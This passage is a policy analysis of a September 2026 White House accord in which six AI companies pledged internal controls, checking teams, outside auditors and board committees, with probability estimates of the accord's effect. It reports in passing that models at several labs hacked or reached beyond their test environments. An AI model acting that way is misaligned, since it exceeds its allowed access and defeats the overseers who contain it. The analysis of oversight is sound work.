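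Imitation can also lead to double counting. Meta might not have published its safety framework without the Seoul commitments, and those might not have included a promise to publish one without the RSP. Both could then have been necessary for the same framework, so their effects can't be added together. Someone judging the Seoul commitments should take the RSP as given, because it already existed, but someone judging the RSP can credit it with part of what the Seoul commitments achieved. That part is smaller the more likely governments were to ask for the same thing anyway.

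## A full judgement of the September 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Some reports use the document's own title, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.) It is too early to know what the accord will achieve. But the evidence of what the signers were doing beforehand is still fresh, and anyone who writes down an estimate now can't adjust it later to fit the results.

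### What the six companies promised

Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The accord sets out four "layers" of controls and audits. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of its text.

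| Layer | What each company promised | What would clearly break it | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Controls | "Implement robust internal controls" on dangerous abilities and on hacking by its models | Having no controls | What counts as robust |
| 2. Checking team | "Empower an internal team" to make sure the controls work | Having no such team | The team's size, powers and independence |
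| 3. Outside assessor | "Partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" | Hiring nobody | How often the assessor looks, and at what |
| 4. Board committee | Designate an independent committee to receive the reports and see that problems get fixed | Naming no committee | Whether a fix must come before a release |

The verb "empower" made the 2023 promise about trust and safety teams hard to score. It is a little easier to score here, because the team has a defined job and an employee would notice if nobody was doing it.

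The third layer is the easiest to check, since a company either has an outside assessor or doesn't. But the assessor only has to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended". If a lab intends to review 1% of its models' sessions for hacking attempts and does so, an auditor could give it a clean report even if 1% is far too little. The company can also choose between an auditor, who would normally check whether staff followed procedures, and an evaluator, who would test the model itself.

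The most specific clause requires controls to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this clause to incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models had all reached beyond their test environments. One more such incident would break the promise on a strict reading, but a looser reading only requires a company to have controls meant to prevent incidents, even if they fail.

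The signed text sets no deadlines and doesn't require any company to publish anything. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the signers' prediction that the four layers will give the public confidence in the technology. But the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so the public would have to trust the companies without necessarily seeing the audit results.

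### What each signer had before 29 September

The table shows what was publicly known about each signer the day before it signed. "Unclear" means there is little public evidence either way. Companies rarely describe their internal teams, so this is weak evidence that a practice was missing.

| | Controls | Checking team | Outside assessor | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Yes, under its RSP | Partly: an officer oversees the RSP | Partly: outside tests, trial reviews and a new promise of embedded evaluators | Partly: the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some Risk Reports |
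| **OpenAI** | Yes, under its Preparedness Framework, with extra monitoring since July | Partly: it had a Safety Advisory Group, but dissolved its Preparedness team in August | Partly: outside tests and the same new promise | Yes: a Safety and Security Committee, independent since 2024 |
| **Google** | Yes, under its Frontier Safety Framework | Partly: an unspecified "governance function" | Partly: government tests, at least once only after release | Audit committee only |
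| **Meta** | Yes, under its own framework | Unclear | Unclear | Audit committee only |
| **xAI** | Partly: a framework and filters on weapons questions | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Nvidia** | Partly: a risk framework, though it mainly sells chips | Unclear | Unclear | Audit committee only |

California's SB-53 and the EU's AI Act already covered much of the first layer, but neither gives a board committee the job described in the accord.

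The fourth layer therefore looks the newest, but it may also be the easiest to satisfy on paper. American stock exchanges already require listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company could each "designate" that committee at their next board meeting without changing anything but the committee's agenda.

### What the labs were already planning

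The strongest evidence about the baseline comes from the weeks just before the signing. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an essay in which Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, endorsed the essay but made no such commitment. Within days OpenAI was also backing a House bill that would make embedded evaluators compulsory, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

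Three of the signers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were also planning an industry standards body. Rubio-Licht traces the talks to an essay that Hassabis published in July, which proposed something like FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. By late September, the three labs had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and hoped to launch it by early 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, summarises reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had said how it would enforce the standards. The labs had first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

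The labs may have made some of these plans because they expected the accord. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in early August to discuss rules for frontier models. But Hassabis published the essay before that meeting, and Trump was still calling AI safety warnings a "hoax" in September. The labs' plans seem more likely to have shaped the accord than to have resulted from it or the prospect of it.

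California was also making it easier to find a credible auditor. On 9 September Governor Newsom signed two laws that set up a system for certifying independent AI evaluators and a register of AI auditors, though neither law requires a lab to hire an auditor. The Illinois law does require outside safety auditors, so any signer it covers would eventually have needed one even without the accord.

The accord may have eased one obstacle to cooperation on safety, the fear of antitrust suits. Ten days before the signing, CNN reported that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots had filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. The accord's signers agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. The White House's invitation may make their lawyers less nervous about those meetings, though it doesn't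 exempt the companies from antitrust law.

### What has happened since

Trump told reporters at the signing that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Within a week he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

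On 3 December this task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. Each company must form its internal team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December, with no penalty for being late (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The control standards and the board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik International, gives 31 January as the date for minimum standards.

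The dates improve the accord because they make it possible to tell when a company has missed a deadline. They also suggest that nine weeks after signing, at least one company had not yet hired an auditor or formed a team, since deadlines would be unnecessary if all six had finished. Oddly, the companies have to hire auditors a month before they agree on the minimum controls that the auditors will presumably check.

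Several signers changed their safety work during the autumn, but it is hard to connect those changes to the accord. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and confirmed three days later that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it made both decisions before the signing. A journalist looking back in December on what the signers did that autumn could easily credit the accord with both decisions.

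### Supporters, critics and the Senate

The administration presented the accord as a success in itself. Trump compared it to a constitution, and his adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reported. Two signers, Amodei and Zuckerberg, were more cautious and called it a start. Amodei said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the framework "in many ways a positive step" but said it left other questions unanswered.

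Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs would reduce the dangers, according to Duball. That is mainly an argument about whether the accord is enough, and it could be right even if the accord changes a lot. Two other critics address more directly whether the audits will change anything. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the question of who audits the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a stricter rule, but the carbon-offset market had the same loophole. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht two weeks before the signing that outside testers can't by themselves change what companies do. Bogen wanted measurement standards, a way to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find.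 The accord includes a version of that duty, but the company's own board enforces it.

The accord's timing makes it look like an attempt to pre-empt legislation. On the day it was signed, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill on access to AI models before their release. He used a procedure that a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

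The accord probably didn't cause that defeat. A single senator can stop a bill that needs unanimous consent, and negotiations on a separate compromise were already stuck. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported this that morning, before the signing. The administration also already preferred cooperation to regulation, as the vice president made clear that day (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

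The accord is more likely to matter for the next attempt at legislation. Opponents can now say that the companies have already promised audits, and senators who would have felt pressure to act may feel less of it. But the signers also wrote that it may make sense to turn these steps into law, and Warner can quote that back to them. It isn't clear which effect will be larger. The estimates below cover only what the six signers do.

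### An estimate for each layer

For the accord, it is easier to rearrange the usual formula so that it starts with the baseline and asks how often the accord would change a company that would otherwise have gone without the practice:

**Effect = (1 − baseline) × chance that the accord changes a holdout**

This gives the same answer as subtracting one probability from the other if the accord never leads a company to drop a practice. The figures are judgements rather than measurements, and they describe a typical signer at the end of June 2027.

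| Practice | Baseline | Chance of changing a holdout | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls against hacking by its own models | 0.80–0.95 | 0.1–0.3 | 0.01–0.06 |
| An internal team that checks those controls | 0.60–0.80 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.04–0.16 |
| An outside auditor or evaluator under contract | 0.50–0.75 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.08–0.30 |
| A board committee that receives the auditor's reports | 0.35–0.60 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.12–0.39 |
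| Publication of the auditor's main findings | 0.20–0.40 | 0.02–0.10 | 0.01–0.08 |

The low end of each effect range uses the highest baseline and the lowest chance of change, and the high end uses the lowest baseline and the highest chance. For the outside auditor, the low end is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.08 and the high end is 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.30.

The baseline for controls is high because the companies had urgent reasons to stop their models from hacking. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed incidents, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over one, and federal officials were investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that ignored those pressures would be unlikely to change because of a one-page pledge. The baseline for the internal team is lower because people who run controls may not want colleagues to check them, and OpenAI had recently disbanded a team with related duties.

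The chance that a company would have hired an outside auditor without the accord differs widely between companies. Suppose it was 0.9 for Anthropic and OpenAI, which had just promised embedded evaluators, 0.7 for Google, 0.4 for Meta and xAI, and 0.2 for Nvidia. The average is 0.58, but most of the accord's effect would come from Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and very little from Anthropic and OpenAI, which talk most about safety. The accord has a fairly high chance of getting a company to hire an auditor when it otherwise wouldn't, because auditors are cheap for companies of this size, the deadline is clear, and the White House will know who missed it.

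The largest effect in the table is on board committees, where the accord might account for one or two of the six. This doesn't show that the fourth layer is the most valuable, because a committee of directors who know little about AI could receive every report and never delay a model. The last row, on publication, is included for contrast. Publication would do more than any of the four layers to show outsiders whether the rest was working, but the accord doesn't require it, so a reluctant company has almost no reason under the accord to publish.

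### How later evidence should move the estimate

A company might hire an auditor to please the White House and then ignore what the auditor finds. So it is worth separately estimating the probability that the accord *binds* a lab, meaning the lab would do something burdensome because of it. A reasonable starting figure is 0.3, because the accord has no penalties and labs have often rewritten burdensome promises.

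Suppose that if the accord binds a lab, there is a 0.5 chance that an audit criticising the lab will be public by the end of 2027, and that if it doesn't, the chance is 0.1. An audit that finds serious faults is better evidence than a clean one, which any company would be happy to release. If a critical audit appears:

**(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.22 ≈ 0.68**

If none appears, each chance is replaced by its complement:

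**(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.15 / 0.78 ≈ 0.19**

All three inputs are judgements, and the answer depends heavily on them.

| Starting chance that it binds | Critical audit if it binds | Critical audit if it doesn't | Chance after seeing one | Chance after seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
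| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

In the fourth row, critical audits become public for reasons other than the accord, perhaps because a state requires it or an employee leaks one. A published audit is then much weaker evidence about the accord. In the fifth row, even a lab that takes the accord seriously usually keeps its audits private. This is quite plausible, since the text requires only private reports, and it means that silence hardly changes the estimate. If the accord did require publication, as in the last row, silence would lower the estimate from 0.3 to 0.05.

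The lack of a published audit is also weak evidence until one has had time to appear. If only a fifth of the audits expected by the end of 2027 would be out by June, the chances in the first row fall to 0.1 and 0.02, and finding no audit in June lowers the estimate only from 0.30 to 0.28.

The 31 December deadline offers an earlier but weaker test. A lab that feels bound might have a 95% chance of meeting it, and one that doesn't might still have an 85% chance, because missing it would annoy the White House and save very little. Meeting it would raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.32, and missing it would cut the estimate to 0.13. News in January that all six companies have hired auditors would show that they had complied, but it should change almost nobody's mind about whether the accord binds them.

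Each result also applies mainly to the company it comes from. A critical audit of Anthropic, which had already promised to give outside evaluators access, would be weak evidence of whether the accord binds Nvidia.

### How to write a pledge that outsiders can test

Most of the uncertainty in these estimates comes from missing details that the companies could have written down when they signed. The table uses invented numbers to show how the accord's third layer could be rewritten to make its effect measurable.

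| What a pledge needs | In the accord | A version outsiders could test |
|---|---|---|
| A dated statement of current practice | None | On 1 January 2027, outsiders had tested four of the company's ten most capable models, and it had budgeted for a fifth |
| The change promised | "Partner with" an outside assessor | Outsiders will test all ten, for at least four weeks each |
| A report after six months | None | On 1 July the company publishes how many they tested, what they found and what it changed |
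| A verifier the lab does not choose | An auditor hired by the company | An assessor drawn by lot from a certified list |

The fifth model the company had budgeted to test matters as much as the four it had already tested. If the July report shows eight models tested, the company has added four since January, but it had already planned to add one, so the pledge probably accounts for at most three. Without the January statement, a critic could say the company had always planned to test eight, and nobody could establish whether that was true.

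A company has an incentive to make its starting point look worse than it is. It could leave planned work out of the statement or postpone it. Some offset projects did something similar when they produced extra waste gas to be paid for destroying it. The verifier should therefore see the budgets and staffing plans from before anyone proposed the pledge, and should check the first statement as carefully as the last report.

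Wang's team proposed this report, due after six months, for the 2023 commitments. The company should publish it on time even if it has nothing good to report, so that a missing report is informative. Companies will object that test results can help attackers or reveal trade secrets. That is a good reason to keep some details private, but a company can publish the number of models tested, serious faults found and faults fixed before release without revealing how to exploit the faults.

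Choosing the verifier at random removes the conflict of interest that weakened verification in the offset market. Under an ordinary auditing contract, an assessor that writes a harsh report risks losing the next contract, and random assignment removes that risk. All six companies could pay into one fund, and the task force could randomly assign an assessor to each. California's new certification system could supply the list of qualified assessors. The labs' own Standards Authority could too, but then the companies would help decide who was qualified to examine them.
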